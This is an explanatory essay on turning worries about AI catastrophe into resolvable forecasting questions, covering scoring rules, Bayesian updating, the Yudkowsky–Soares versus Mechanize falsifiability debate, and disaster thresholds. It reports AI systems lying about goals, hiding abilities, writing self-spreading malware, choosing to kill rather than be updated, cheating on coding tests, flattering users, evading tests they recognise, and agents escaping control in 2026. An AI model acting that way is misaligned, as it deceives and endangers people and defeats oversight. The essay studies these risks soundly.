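# Turning catastrophic AI worries into resolvable predictions: which ones can be checked and which cannot

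## What a resolvable prediction is, and the worries in question

A resolvable prediction is a claim about the future that can be judged true or false at a stated time, using written rules. Forecasters have used such claims for decades on elections, wars and bond prices. Researchers and forecasting websites have more recently begun writing them about catastrophes that artificial intelligence (AI) might cause. Informed people disagree widely about these catastrophes, and it would be better to learn who is right before one happens.

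The worry that AI could escape our control is sensible, but two people can watch the same events and still disagree about whether it came true. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that in July 2026 AI agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escaped its control and attacked another AI company. Anyone who had voiced the worry could call that a confirmation, and those who had dismissed it could answer that life went on as before.

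Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* shows what must be added to an everyday worry to make it resolvable. The full question is whether such an incident will cause over $100 million in damages in 2026, which sets a threshold and a date. The rules, which an AI system drafted, define the event as a credible, documented incident in which an AI system behaves in ways its developers did not intend, evades human oversight or acts autonomously to harmful effect. The damage must follow directly from the uncontrolled behaviour, so harm from people misusing a system, or from a system that worked as designed, does not count. A question also needs a resolver, meaning the person, panel or source that decides the outcome. The rules list incident databases, court documents, regulatory filings and major news outlets, but they do not specify who judges the outcome. On Manifold, the question's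 creator normally does.

Even these rules left it unclear whether incidents from earlier in 2026, before the market opened, would count. One trader had to ask in the comments, and they do count. Traders have put the chance of a yes at 25%. Under these rules, the July attack matters only if someone can trace more than $100 million of damage to it.

A forecasting question is a question about the future with resolution criteria, the written rules for what counts as yes or no. In a public bet, people who disagree stake money or reputation on opposite answers under public terms. A prediction market lets many people bet by trading shares. If a share pays $1 on a yes and sells for 25 cents, the market's implied probability is 25%, and a trader who believes the chance is 40% expects to gain 15 cents by buying one.

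Four organisations come up again and again:

- Metaculus is a forecasting website where users enter probabilities directly instead of trading, and the site publishes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight.
- Manifold is a prediction market where anyone can write a question and people trade mostly in play money.
- Polymarket is a real-money prediction market. The magazine Asterisk (2026) found that sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections make up over 80% of its trading, and that AI markets there and on its rival Kalshi mostly concern which lab will have the top model.
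- The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) studies forecasting by putting questions to experts and to superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* introduced the results of its 2022 tournament, which brought both groups together on threats to humanity's future.

### Falsifiable and resolvable

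"Falsifiable" and "resolvable" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. "Falsifiable" comes from the philosopher Karl Popper and describes theories. A theory is falsifiable if it rules out some possible observation. For example, Newton's mechanics rules out most of the paths a planet might take, so observing a planet on one of those paths would count against the theory. "Resolvable" describes questions, and requires only that a question's rules will produce an answer on the date set for resolving it.

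A question can be resolvable without testing any interesting theory. Whether the Boston Red Sox will win the World Series is easy to resolve, for example, but the answer wouldn't bear on any such theory. "AI will one day take over" can't be refuted, because no number of years without a takeover contradicts "one day". Adding "before 2040" makes it a candidate for resolution, but if 2040 arrived without a takeover, only the dated sentence would be refuted. The theory behind it, about how AI systems acquire goals and what they do next, would survive unless it had implied the date. The common charge that AI doom is unfalsifiable is about theories, so a longer list of questions does not by itself answer it.

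### Scoring a probability

Most people who worry about AI give disaster a probability, such as 5% or 30%. A single outcome cannot refute either estimate, but a record of many forecasts can show whether a forecaster is overconfident. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent two decades collecting forecasts from political experts. In EA Global's *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, he said that when experts said they were 85% confident, they were right roughly 65% or 70% of the time.

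The usual yardstick is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower is better. In December 2024 the forecasters on Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024) gave a 5% chance that such a report would appear before the new year. None did. Their score was 0.05² = 0.0025. Had it gone the other way, it would have been 0.95² = 0.9025. Answering 50% to everything earns 0.25 every time. (Some researchers add up the squared gaps for both the yes and the no, which doubles all these figures.)

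Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, explained that the rule exists to make people report what they really believe. The algebra is short. If someone believes the chance is q and reports p, the score they should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on the report, so setting p equal to q minimizes the expected score. Someone who believes 5% and reports it expects a score of 0.0475. Inflating the figure to 20% to get attention raises that to 0.07. Rounding it down to zero raises it only to 0.05, a very small penalty for ignoring a real danger. Other scoring rules penalize false certainty much more heavily. Tetlock compared the harshest to capital punishment, because a forecaster who claims certainty and is wrong can never recover.

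Participants in Tetlock's later tournaments sometimes objected that each event was unique, so no probability could be assigned to it. The practical answer was to judge forecasters on many questions together. Nobody can rerun the Syrian civil war, but a forecaster who also answers questions on Greek membership of the eurozone and Spanish bond yields builds up a record. That record is decent evidence of how accurate the forecaster will be on similar questions, but much weaker evidence of how accurate they will be on human extinction, which no one has a record of forecasting.

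### Why quiet years teach so little

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI disaster at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.1%, a tenfold difference that ought to matter a great deal for policy. A year then passes without a disaster. That outcome had a probability of 0.99 under the first forecast and 0.999 under the second, so the likelihood ratio of the first to the second is 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991, which slightly favours the second. Someone who began at even odds between the two would now give the first a 49.8% chance of being right.

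Ten years without a disaster bring that down to 47.7%. The odds against the worried forecaster reach two to one after about 77 such years, and ten to one after about 254. A single disaster, by contrast, shifts the odds tenfold towards the worried forecaster in one year. These calculations assume that the yearly risk stays constant. Many people who worry about AI think it climbs as systems grow more capable, and on that view the early years without a disaster are even weaker evidence.

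A real case is similar. On Metaculus, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked in *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* whether an AI cyberattack would be widely blamed for such a disaster by the end of 2024. The community forecast was 1%, and the question resolved no, which gives a Brier score of 0.0001. A forecaster who had said 0.1% would have scored 0.000001, and that gap is too small to tell the two apart.

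Uneventful years do count against forecasts of high risk, though. After five of them, someone who gave even odds of disaster each year will have assigned about 32 times less probability to what happened than someone who gave 0.1%. Uneventful years are poor evidence only between forecasts that are all low, but much of the serious disagreement over any given year is between such forecasts. One way to get better evidence is to ask about events other than the disaster. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, advise looking for events whose likelihood ratio is well away from 1 and whose probability is well above zero. Useful questions fall somewhere between a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo, which would be strong evidence about the risk of nuclear extinction but almost certainly won't happen, and deadly naval skirmishes in the South China Sea, which are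 far more likely but would be weak evidence.

### The worries

"AI catastrophe" covers several different fears, and a question written for one of them can miss the others completely.

- Biological and cyber attacks with AI help: people who mean harm use AI to make a pathogen or break into vital systems when they could not have managed it alone.
- Loss of control and takeover: AI systems act against their operators' wishes in ways the operators cannot reliably stop, and in the extreme case gain decisive power over human affairs that people did not mean to hand over.
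- Extinction: AI leads, by whatever route, to the death of every human being.
- Gradual disempowerment: human influence slowly declines as AI takes over work, decisions and institutions, with no single seizure of power.
- Concentration of power: a small group uses AI to do without the workers, officials and soldiers whose cooperation rulers have always needed.
- Lock-in: bad values become permanent because AI gives whoever holds them the means to keep them in force indefinitely.

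These worries overlap, and some can lead to others. They also differ in size. On Metaculus, 329 forecasters gave a 30% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one happens, would cut the human population by 95% or more. By that estimate, most AI catastrophes would leave more than 5% of humanity alive, and a question about extinction would resolve as no in all those cases. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) is a survey with a far lower bar, covering events that kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the chance of such an event by 2050 at 62% and the median superforecaster put it at 70%, but neither figure is much help in estimating the chance of a takeover.

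### Three tests

A prediction drawn from one of these worries is worth having only if it can be resolved, it accurately reflects the worry, and the answer comes early enough to be useful.

Whether a question can be settled is the easiest of these to check in advance. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend the Clairvoyance Test, which they credit to Tetlock. A question passes if a clairvoyant could look into the future and say definitively whether its criteria came true. One of the site's examples of a question that does poorly on this test is whether an AI will exhibit a goal that its human creators did not supply. The clairvoyant could see everything the system ever does and still not know the answer, because nobody has said what a goal is or how to tell one kind from another. The site recommends breaking a vague theme into several specific questions. For American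 decline, it suggests asking about the country's place in the GDP rankings, the dollar's standing as a reserve currency, and the size of the public debt.

Some questions may not be resolvable even that way. In 2023 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned *AI safety forecasting questions*, a long list that marks some entries as possibly unresolvable. One is how much risk of extinction or permanent takeover comes from the first training run ten or a hundred times the size of GPT-4's. The list suggests a "resolution council", a panel that would settle such questions by judgment, but says the panel wouldn't necessarily know more than the forecasters about this one.

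A question is faithful if it resolves yes when the feared event has happened and no when it has not. Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027* (2026) concerns whether there will be confirmation that the agents in the July attack took any of OpenAI's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. A copy outside the company's control would be serious, and forecasters put the chance of a yes at 7%. But if the agents took the weights and nobody finds out in time, the question will resolve no. A question can also resolve yes over something much less severe than the feared event. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), puts the incidents of summer 2026 at Level 2 on IST's loss-of-control scale, which runs to Level 5. A question that Level 2 events can satisfy is a fair test for those events, but a yes would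 not show that anything more severe had happened.

The more diffuse a worry is, the harder it is to capture faithfully in a resolvable prediction. Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment*, which began in an FRI study, turns disempowerment into a list of reportable events, including AI systems freezing assets. A resolver can probably establish whether assets were frozen, but can't determine from the record whether that amounts to people losing their say over their own affairs.

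A prediction also has to resolve soon enough to inform decisions. Tetlock collected some very long forecasts as a side exercise in his early research. According to *Long range subjective probability* (2016), the 25-year ones came due in 2022 and the 100-year ones will come due in 2097, which is too late to help anyone decide what to do about AI now. The same research found that forecasts were less accurate the further off an event was, although it had no data bearing directly on whether forecasting becomes futile beyond three to five years.

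The three tests conflict with each other, a point Tetlock has made for years in terms of rigor and relevance. Questions that anyone can settle quickly and cleanly tend to have doubtful relevance to the long-run danger, and those that plainly matter tend to be vague or take decades to resolve. Karger and colleagues propose a mixed portfolio of rigorous questions whose relevance is uncertain and relevant questions that may never resolve cleanly. That seems right, but a portfolio helps only if the quick questions bear on the slow ones. The simplest way to pick the quick questions is to ask informed people for their hunches, and Karger and colleagues admit that they have no objective way to check whether those people are choosing well.

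## Working out what a worry predicts before the disaster

Every worry about AI rests on a threat model, a step-by-step account of how the harm would come about. The first task is to identify which of those steps people could observe before the last one. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit Earth can say where telescopes should find it next month, and anyone can check that long before the impact. If a theory of AI catastrophe makes no similar predictions, no one can test it before the catastrophe.

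Critics say this is true of the best-known such theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set out in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its central claim, quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, is that if anyone builds a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) with anything like current methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die.

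### The complaint

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published in June 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen asked people who warn of extinction, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He also asked how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. By his account, the usual answer was that nobody can prove it won't happen. The question about the danger zone is the most useful of the three, because people could answer it without a catastrophe. Andreessen also asserted that AI has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster will, which needs a testable hypothesis as much as the extinction warnings do.

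Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a more careful version of the case in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They have a stake in the answer because they founded the AI company Mechanize, and they begin by noting that their critics expect their work to destroy the world. They say it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. But they argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is about present training methods. It holds that gradient descent, which adjusts a model's internal numbers bit by bit to improve its score, produces AIs with preferences very unlike ours. The theory should therefore make predictions about the systems gradient descent has already produced. If it makes predictions only about future superintelligences, they call it "functionally unfalsifiable".

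They also object to how Yudkowsky and Soares responded to large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The pair were writing about AI long before LLMs existed. According to Barnett and colleagues, the pair foresaw neither LLMs nor how easy it would be to make such capable models behave in a friendly way, and then said that their theory had been compatible with the new evidence all along. Barnett and colleagues think it makes no difference whether the pair reinterpreted their old claims or the claims were always too vague to conflict with any evidence.

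Barnett and colleagues' best-known argument compares AIs to a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. Millions of people use AIs every day, often in situations that never came up in training, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly talk is weak evidence, because developers repeatedly trained the models to talk that way and many different goals could produce it. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same reasoning would apply to the coworker. The cookies could be a kindness or a plot to poison everyone, and one could even say that most possible reasons for sharing cookies are not generous. But the poisoning theory is implausible without specific evidence of a plot.

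The analogy shows that "some other goal could explain this" is true of any behaviour, so it can't be evidence for a sinister goal. It is less convincing as reassurance, because we trust the coworker from long experience of coworkers, very few of whom poison anyone, and we have no such background knowledge about AIs. The cookies would also be weaker evidence of kindness if the company had trained the coworker for months to hand them out.

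### Six cases, two readings

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence from existing systems. In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, part of their book's online supplement, they compare an AI that deeply wants to help with one whose odder drives happen to line up with helpfulness in ordinary conditions. Both would behave well most of the time, so they look at edge cases and list six:

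- An early version of Claude Opus 4, a model made by the company Anthropic, lied about its goals, hid its abilities and tried to write self-spreading malware.
- In a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic devised, nine out of ten models from several companies acted out a willingness to kill a person rather than undergo an update.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on hard coding problems. One user reported that it would apologise when caught and then cheat again somewhere harder to spot.
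- Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced antisemitic posts and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Chatbots fed some users' delusions, in cases that involved psychosis and suicide.

They write that these cases are just what an "alien drives" theory predicts, and that they contrast sharply with the theory that AIs are easy to make nice. Barnett and colleagues argue that the list fits a "human drives" theory better, because all six behaviours are recognisably human. They point out that Hitler, for example, was a real person and antisemitic, and add that the behaviours are rare.

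The list is decent evidence against the view that making AIs nice is easy. It does little to show whether their drives are alien or human, since people also blackmail, cheat and flatter. But it is hard to say what an AI would have to do to count against the "human drives" theory, because almost any misconduct has a human precedent. Barnett and colleagues complain of the same fault. Behaviour that people seldom show would be a better test. S.K., in a line-by-line reply to the Mechanize essay on a discussion forum, points to a ChatGPT model that developed a persona obsessed with spirals and had users post about it on Reddit. The supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies mentions a Claude model that kept walling Minecraft players into a small box to "protect" them. Collecting more examples like these, and counting how often they occur, would do more to show whether AI drives are alien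 or human than rereading the six cases.

Settling this question might not change much, though. S.K. notes that human drives wouldn't guarantee safety, given what people have done to each other. If Barnett and colleagues are right about human drives, one step in Yudkowsky and Soares' argument fails, but an AI as selfish as an ordinary person and far more powerful would still be frightening.

The supplement also warns against assuming that lessons from LLMs will carry over to superintelligence. If present models are a poor guide, the six cases are only weak evidence for the theory, just as good behaviour is only weak evidence against it. Yudkowsky and Soares have a sound reason to discount friendliness in ordinary use, since both theories predict it. That reason doesn't extend to good behaviour in edge cases, where by their own account the theories make different predictions.

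### Knowing the end without the path

Yudkowsky's general answer to the demand for early predictions is that the end of a process can be easier to predict than its stages. The usual example is chess, where anyone playing Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, can predict that they will lose without being able to predict its moves. Radioactive decay is a cleaner example from physics. An atom with a half-life of one minute may decay in the next second or in ten minutes, but the chance that it lasts an hour is 1 in 2⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion.

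An outcome can be predictable even when the path to it is not. People can predict that Stockfish will win at chess, and how fast a radioactive sample will decay, because they have watched Stockfish win a great many games and have measured decay in enormous numbers of atoms. Nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence. The chess comparison also assumes that humanity faces a single opponent, that the opponent wants to win, and that its gain must be our loss, all of which critics dispute. Arguing from endpoints works better for showing that something is possible. People who watched birds could reasonably conclude that heavy things can fly, without knowing what an aircraft would look like, but they couldn't have predicted when the first crash would happen or how many people it would kill.

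A theory that predicts the endpoint usually also predicts something about the path to it. Climate models can't forecast the weather two months ahead, but those that project the climate of 2100 also project that of 2050. People who argue that only the endpoint is predictable therefore don't have to say which company will build the dangerous system, or in what year, but they should still be able to say something about the years before.

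Yudkowsky and Soares have a more specific reason to expect little warning. They divide the future into a time before an AI could kill everyone and a time after. In the first period, the AI is too weak to win or to resist having its goals changed, but in the second it must never try, because it would succeed. Engineers can test their ideas only in the first period, and the ideas must then work on the first try in the second. On this view, a long run of good test results could be genuine and still be weak evidence about an AI that could kill everyone. S.K. gives two more reasons to expect little warning. Leading models can probably tell when someone is testing them, and a model that could neither survive on its own nor take over would gain nothing by trying. If so, the lack of plots, which Barnett and colleagues cite, is also what we should expect if the worry is correct.

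A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues argued that the relevant behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, and that when researchers do produce it in a laboratory, people dismiss the set-up as unrealistic. This complaint about sceptics is fair, because someone who rejects laboratory demonstrations as artificial, and can't wait until the behaviour appears outside the laboratory, has also shielded a belief from the evidence.

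Barnett and colleagues reject the sharp line between the time before AIs could conquer the world and the time after. They place Microsoft between a powerless agent and one that could conquer the world, because nobody can simply switch it off but it can't wipe out humanity either. They expect AIs to pass through the same middle range, giving people time to see problems and fix them. They say this is how models became much more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5.

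Events can help settle this part of the dispute. If Barnett and colleagues are right, AIs in the middle range should fail visibly, and the repairs should last as models get stronger. Yudkowsky and Soares should expect the repairs to improve surface behavior but fail in unfamiliar conditions. Both sides could have put numbers on these predictions before the AI agents' break-ins of 2026, and they could do so for the next generation of models.

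### Who owes the evidence

Some defenders of the worry say that critics who call it untestable hold an equally untestable view. Suppose a worried forecaster and a relaxed one both expect AI to grow more capable, to behave well in ordinary use and to misbehave now and then. They disagree only about whether this ends in disaster, so nothing that happens before the outcome can favour either forecast.

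Defenders add that how testable the worry is depends on who disputes it. Against people who thought human-level AI was centuries away, the worried camp did make predictions, and has done well on them. Many sceptics have since accepted that such AI is coming and deny only that it will be deadly, which leaves much less to test. When Hickey argued in *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence* that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* was unfalsifiable, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave a similar defence. Kokotajlo recalled one bold near-term prediction in the book, that the surge of progress in AI would continue instead of collapsing, and agreed that more such predictions would have made the book more impressive. But Kokotajlo said that a book without them is only weakly unfalsifiable, as are almost all books on almost any subject.

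Evidence for the worried theory over the relaxed one is equally evidence against the relaxed one, and the reverse also holds. An observation that is five times as likely under one theory as under the other favors it by that factor, and an observation equally likely under both favors neither. This symmetry breaks down for an undated claim such as "AI will one day take over", because a takeover would refute its denial but nothing can refute the claim itself. The two camps may also differ in their willingness to commit to predictions, and if one avoids bets that the other keeps offering, it is reasonable to criticize it for that.

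A claim that is hard to check can still be true. In 1800 nobody could check whether the far side of the Moon had mountains, and it does. If untestability were evidence against a claim, it would also be evidence against the claim's denial.

The claim that an AI pursuing almost any goal hard enough would kill everyone may be hard to test safely, even if it is true. In any simulated world simple enough to analyse, a programmer can list all the ways the simulated people might die and penalise the AI for each one, which removes the danger. Nobody can write such a list for the real world. The claim could therefore be true of the real world but fail in every setting where researchers can safely test it. This answers the suspicion that people who make the claim are being evasive, but it isn't evidence that the claim is true.

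Critics reasonably respond that when the evidence can't separate two theories, people are left with the odds they started with, so they have to argue about those odds instead. Critics think the claim that everyone will die, whoever builds the machine, should start with low odds because it is specific and surprising, while its denial covers every other outcome. Moving from 10% to 95% confidence in the claim takes evidence that is 171 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Near-term results can't provide that evidence if the theory predicts the same results as everyone else.

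Yudkowsky and Soares would say that a good outcome is the more specific claim, because they think most goals an AI might have lead to outcomes that people don't survive. History doesn't settle the starting odds either. Andreessen cited an archive of past panics about new technology, and the writer Alan Jacobs, annotating Andreessen's essay, asked whether anyone had ever correctly predicted harm from a technology and where those people were in the archive. A collection of failed warnings can't show how often warnings fail. The counter-reply is a strong argument against near-certainty of disaster, but it doesn't justify treating a 10% chance as zero.

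### The dispute in numbers

Bayes' rule gives the probability that someone should assign to a claim after seeing a result. For a worry W and a result R, it is

P(W given R) = P(R given W) × P(W) ÷ [P(R given W) × P(W) + P(R given not-W) × P(not-W)].

Suppose someone gives the worry a 10% chance of being true, and a laboratory then tests an AI for sabotage, which means deliberately spoiling work the AI is supposed to do. If the worry is false, the tests have a 98% chance of coming back clean. The other 2% allows for odd behaviour with no larger meaning. These figures are invented to show how the probabilities depend on each other.

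How far clean tests should lower the probability of the worry depends on how likely they would be if the worry were true. If the worry includes the claim that a dangerous AI would hide the danger, clean tests are likely even when the worry is true, with a probability of perhaps 0.9. The chance that the worry is true and the tests are clean is then 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the chance that it is false and the tests are clean is 0.98 × 0.9 = 0.882. Clean tests therefore lower the probability of the worry from 10% to 0.09 ÷ 0.972, or 9.3%. If the worry implies that the danger would show, clean tests might have a probability of only 0.3 when it is true. Someone who can't decide between these could use 0.6.

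| What the worry says a dangerous AI would do | Chance of clean tests if the worry is true | Belief after clean tests | Belief after sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide | 0.9 | 9.3% | 36% |
| Either | 0.6 | 6.4% | 69% |
| Show | 0.3 | 3.3% | 80% |

A theory that loses little from evidence against it also gains less from evidence for it. Someone who expects the AI to hide its behavior barely lowers their belief when the tests are clean, but for the same reason their belief rises only to 36% when the AI is caught. If they put the probability of clean tests, assuming the worry is true, at 0.98 instead of 0.9, their belief would stay at 10% whatever the tests showed.

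This follows because the possible later beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the starting belief. If someone expects hiding, their belief has a 97.2% chance of falling to 9.3% and a 2.8% chance of rising to 36%, which averages to 10%.

The complaint about explaining data after the fact is that it lets people combine conclusions that no single set of expectations allows. A worried person can say "it would hide" after clean tests and end up at 9.3%, but say "this is just what I expected" after sabotage and end up at 80%. Sceptics can cheat in the other direction by taking clean tests as strong reassurance (3.3%) and dismissing sabotage as an artificial result (36%). Both kinds of reasoning are common in these arguments.

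Improving the test is a better use of effort than repeating it. Ten clean results would lower the estimate of someone who expects hiding to 4.5% if the tests were independent, but an AI that can hide in one test can probably hide in the next nine, so the true figure may be much closer to 9.3%. If the AI can't tell the test from ordinary work, even someone who expects dangerous AIs to hide should put the chance that a dangerous AI gets a clean result well below 0.9, which makes the worry easier to test.

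### Writing it down first

Since the cheating happens after the results come in, the remedy is for each side to write down beforehand what it expects and how strongly. One reply to Hickey suggested something similar, that experts agree on which observations would be more or less likely if Bostrom's claims were true. It also warned that they would disagree about what counts as evidence at all, for instance about whether the structure of bird brains is evidence of how fast AI could improve. It is better to discover such disagreements before making the observation.

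1. Break the threat model into separate claims and find the ones that people could check early. Another reply to Hickey reduced the worry to three: superintelligence is possible, nobody knows how to align one (make it reliably want what its makers intend), and an unaligned one could be catastrophic. Building a superintelligence would prove that it is possible, and a method shown to align one would refute the claim that nobody knows how. The claim about catastrophe is about the size of a risk, so no single result will settle it.
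2. Choose an observation that will come in whether or not disaster follows, and describe it closely enough that both sides would recognise it. "AI will behave strangely" is no use. "In the next round of tests, the model will spoil at least one task and conceal having done so" is much better.
3. Have each side write down how probable the observation is on its own theory. If the two numbers are close, note that the result won't settle anything, and hold both sides to that afterwards.
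4. Work out what each possible result would do to each person's belief. Anyone who dislikes the answer should change their numbers now.
5. Look at the result and use the numbers as written. A new explanation for a surprise is a new version of the theory, and it needs a new prediction before it earns any credit.

The numbers will be guesses, and a small change in one can change the answer a lot. If the person who expects hiding had written 0.8 instead of 0.9, clean tests would have left their estimate at 8.3%, hardly any different, but sabotage would have raised it to 53% instead of 36%. It would be very easy to persuade oneself to switch from one guess to the other after seeing the result.

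## Fixing the event, the size, the cause and the judge

Two people can write down their probabilities for an event and still disagree later about whether it happened. To avoid that, they need to agree beforehand on what counts as one event, how big it has to be, what would make AI its cause and who will decide. These choices can change a probability more than a year of AI news does, so two forecasts of "an AI disaster" may be barely comparable.

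### One event or several

Suppose a fault in self-driving cars kills two people a week. After a year 104 people have died, and whether that counts as a disaster with at least 100 deaths depends on the question's rules. Four questions on Manifold differ on this. *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* covers only single events, so the answer would be no. *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* has versions for eight sizes, from 100 deaths to a billion, and adds up deaths from the same glitch over months, so the answer to the 100-death version would probably be yes. *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause* combines incidents from different AI systems if they fall within 365 days. *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, allows only three days.

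A three-day window suits a worry about sudden failure but misses a fault that kills people gradually. With a long window, a question could resolve yes because of a technology that saved far more people than it killed. In Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?*, the creator ruled that deaths from a fleet of self-driving cars count as they accumulate, even if the cars are safer than human drivers, provided an official report or a major news outlet blames the AI.

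### How many deaths, how much damage

FRI has asked the same people about a fairly small disaster and an enormous one. They belong to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which receives five or six forecasting questions roughly once a month. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) counted 339 experts who had completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public also answer the questions. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year, with prizes for accuracy and for well-argued explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

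FRI mostly picked the experts for their prominence rather than at random, and people who accept such an invitation may differ from those who ignore it. About 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement that has paid for much of the research on AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Staff of the top AI labs made up 18% of the invited group but only 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the invited group, and the results hardly changed. This is good evidence that those two imbalances didn't matter much, but reweighting can't correct for differences that nobody measured.

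LEAP's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered catastrophes. Its two thresholds are far apart, and other forecasters and lawmakers have set different ones. One is in California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. In late 2025 Metaculus also listed two questions about AI malfunctions alongside dschwarz and will_aldred's question on cyberattacks. Where a threshold has both a death toll and a damage figure, meeting either is enough.

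| Question or law | Deaths | Damage | Damage per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini's question, per step of the scale | 1,000 | $1 billion | $1 million |
| Metaculus, smaller malfunction | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| SB 53 | more than 50 killed or seriously injured | more than $1 billion | $20 million |
| Metaculus, larger malfunction | 1,000 | $200 billion | $200 million |
| LEAP, harm event | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |
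| LEAP, catastrophe | more than 10% of humanity within five years | no figure | n/a |
| FRI's 2022 tournament, extinction | all but fewer than 5,000 people | no figure | n/a |

The last column divides the damage by the deaths to show how much destruction each threshold treats as equivalent to one death. The figures differ by a factor of 2,000. I doubt anyone meant them as prices for a life, but they change what the questions are about. LEAP's harm event is in practice a question about deaths, because a single plane crash can kill 50 people, while $100 billion is about the damage done by the costliest American hurricanes. A cyberattack that destroyed $50 billion of property and killed nobody would do fifty times the damage California's threshold requires, but only half of what LEAP's requires.

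Thresholds like these are partly arbitrary. An earlier version of California's SB 53 set its threshold at more than 100 people, according to a State Assembly committee analysis, and legislators had halved it by September 2025. Inflation also lowers the real value of a dollar threshold. At 2% a year, $100 billion in 2050 would buy what about $62 billion buys now, so a long-running question should state amounts in a fixed year's dollars, as Metaculus does with 2021 dollars.

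The Forecasting Research Institute found that the public gave the harm event a 35% chance by the end of 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert and 70% for the median superforecaster. If the event does happen, both experts and superforecasters thought there was a 50% chance it would come by 2035 and a 25% chance by 2031. Multiplying the experts' medians gives an overall chance of roughly 31% by 2035 and 15% by 2031. Metaculus forecasters were much more worried, giving the smaller malfunction an 80% chance before 2032 and the larger one 40%. The smaller malfunction requires twice as many deaths as LEAP's event and has 19 fewer years to happen, but its damage threshold is a hundred times lower, which may explain much of the gap.

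Panellists estimated the probability of the catastrophe separately under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

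The 62% and the 5% apply to different events, so they don't conflict. Panellists expected the harm event to come mostly from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, with military systems next. Someone could be nearly certain that AI will bring down a power grid and kill 50 people, and still think that it will never kill 800 million. Some panellists expected early disasters to lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity, so the smaller event might even make the larger one less likely. Neither question covers a takeover that leaves people alive.

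### Joining the sizes with a curve

If small and large disasters lay on one curve, the small ones would be evidence about the large. *The curve of AI death* proposes such a curve, on the grounds that plagues, wars and financial disasters all follow a power law. The chance of a disaster that kills at least x people is then

P(at least x deaths) = C × x^(−α),

where C sets how common disasters are and α sets how quickly they thin out as they get bigger. Each tenfold increase in deaths multiplies the probability by 10^(−α). For wars, α averages about 1.6, which means that of the wars that reach any given size, about 2.5% go on to reach ten times that size.

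The eight Manifold markets on disasters before 2040 are meant to trace this curve. At one point their prices were 78% for at least 100 deaths, 60% for 1,000, 36% for 10,000, 29% for 100,000, 25% for a million, 18% for 10 million, 16% for 100 million and 7% for a billion. Going from 78% to 7% in seven tenfold steps implies an α of about 0.15. If traders had started from the same 78% and used the slope for wars, the chance of a billion deaths would have been about one in 200 billion. Saying that AI disasters follow a power law therefore means very little until somebody fixes the slope, and there is no record of large AI disasters from which to estimate it. There is such a record for pandemics. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, counted four in the past century that were large enough, which gives a 1 − 0.96¹⁰ = 33.5% chance of another within ten years. Its members' estimates ranged from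 10% to 30%.

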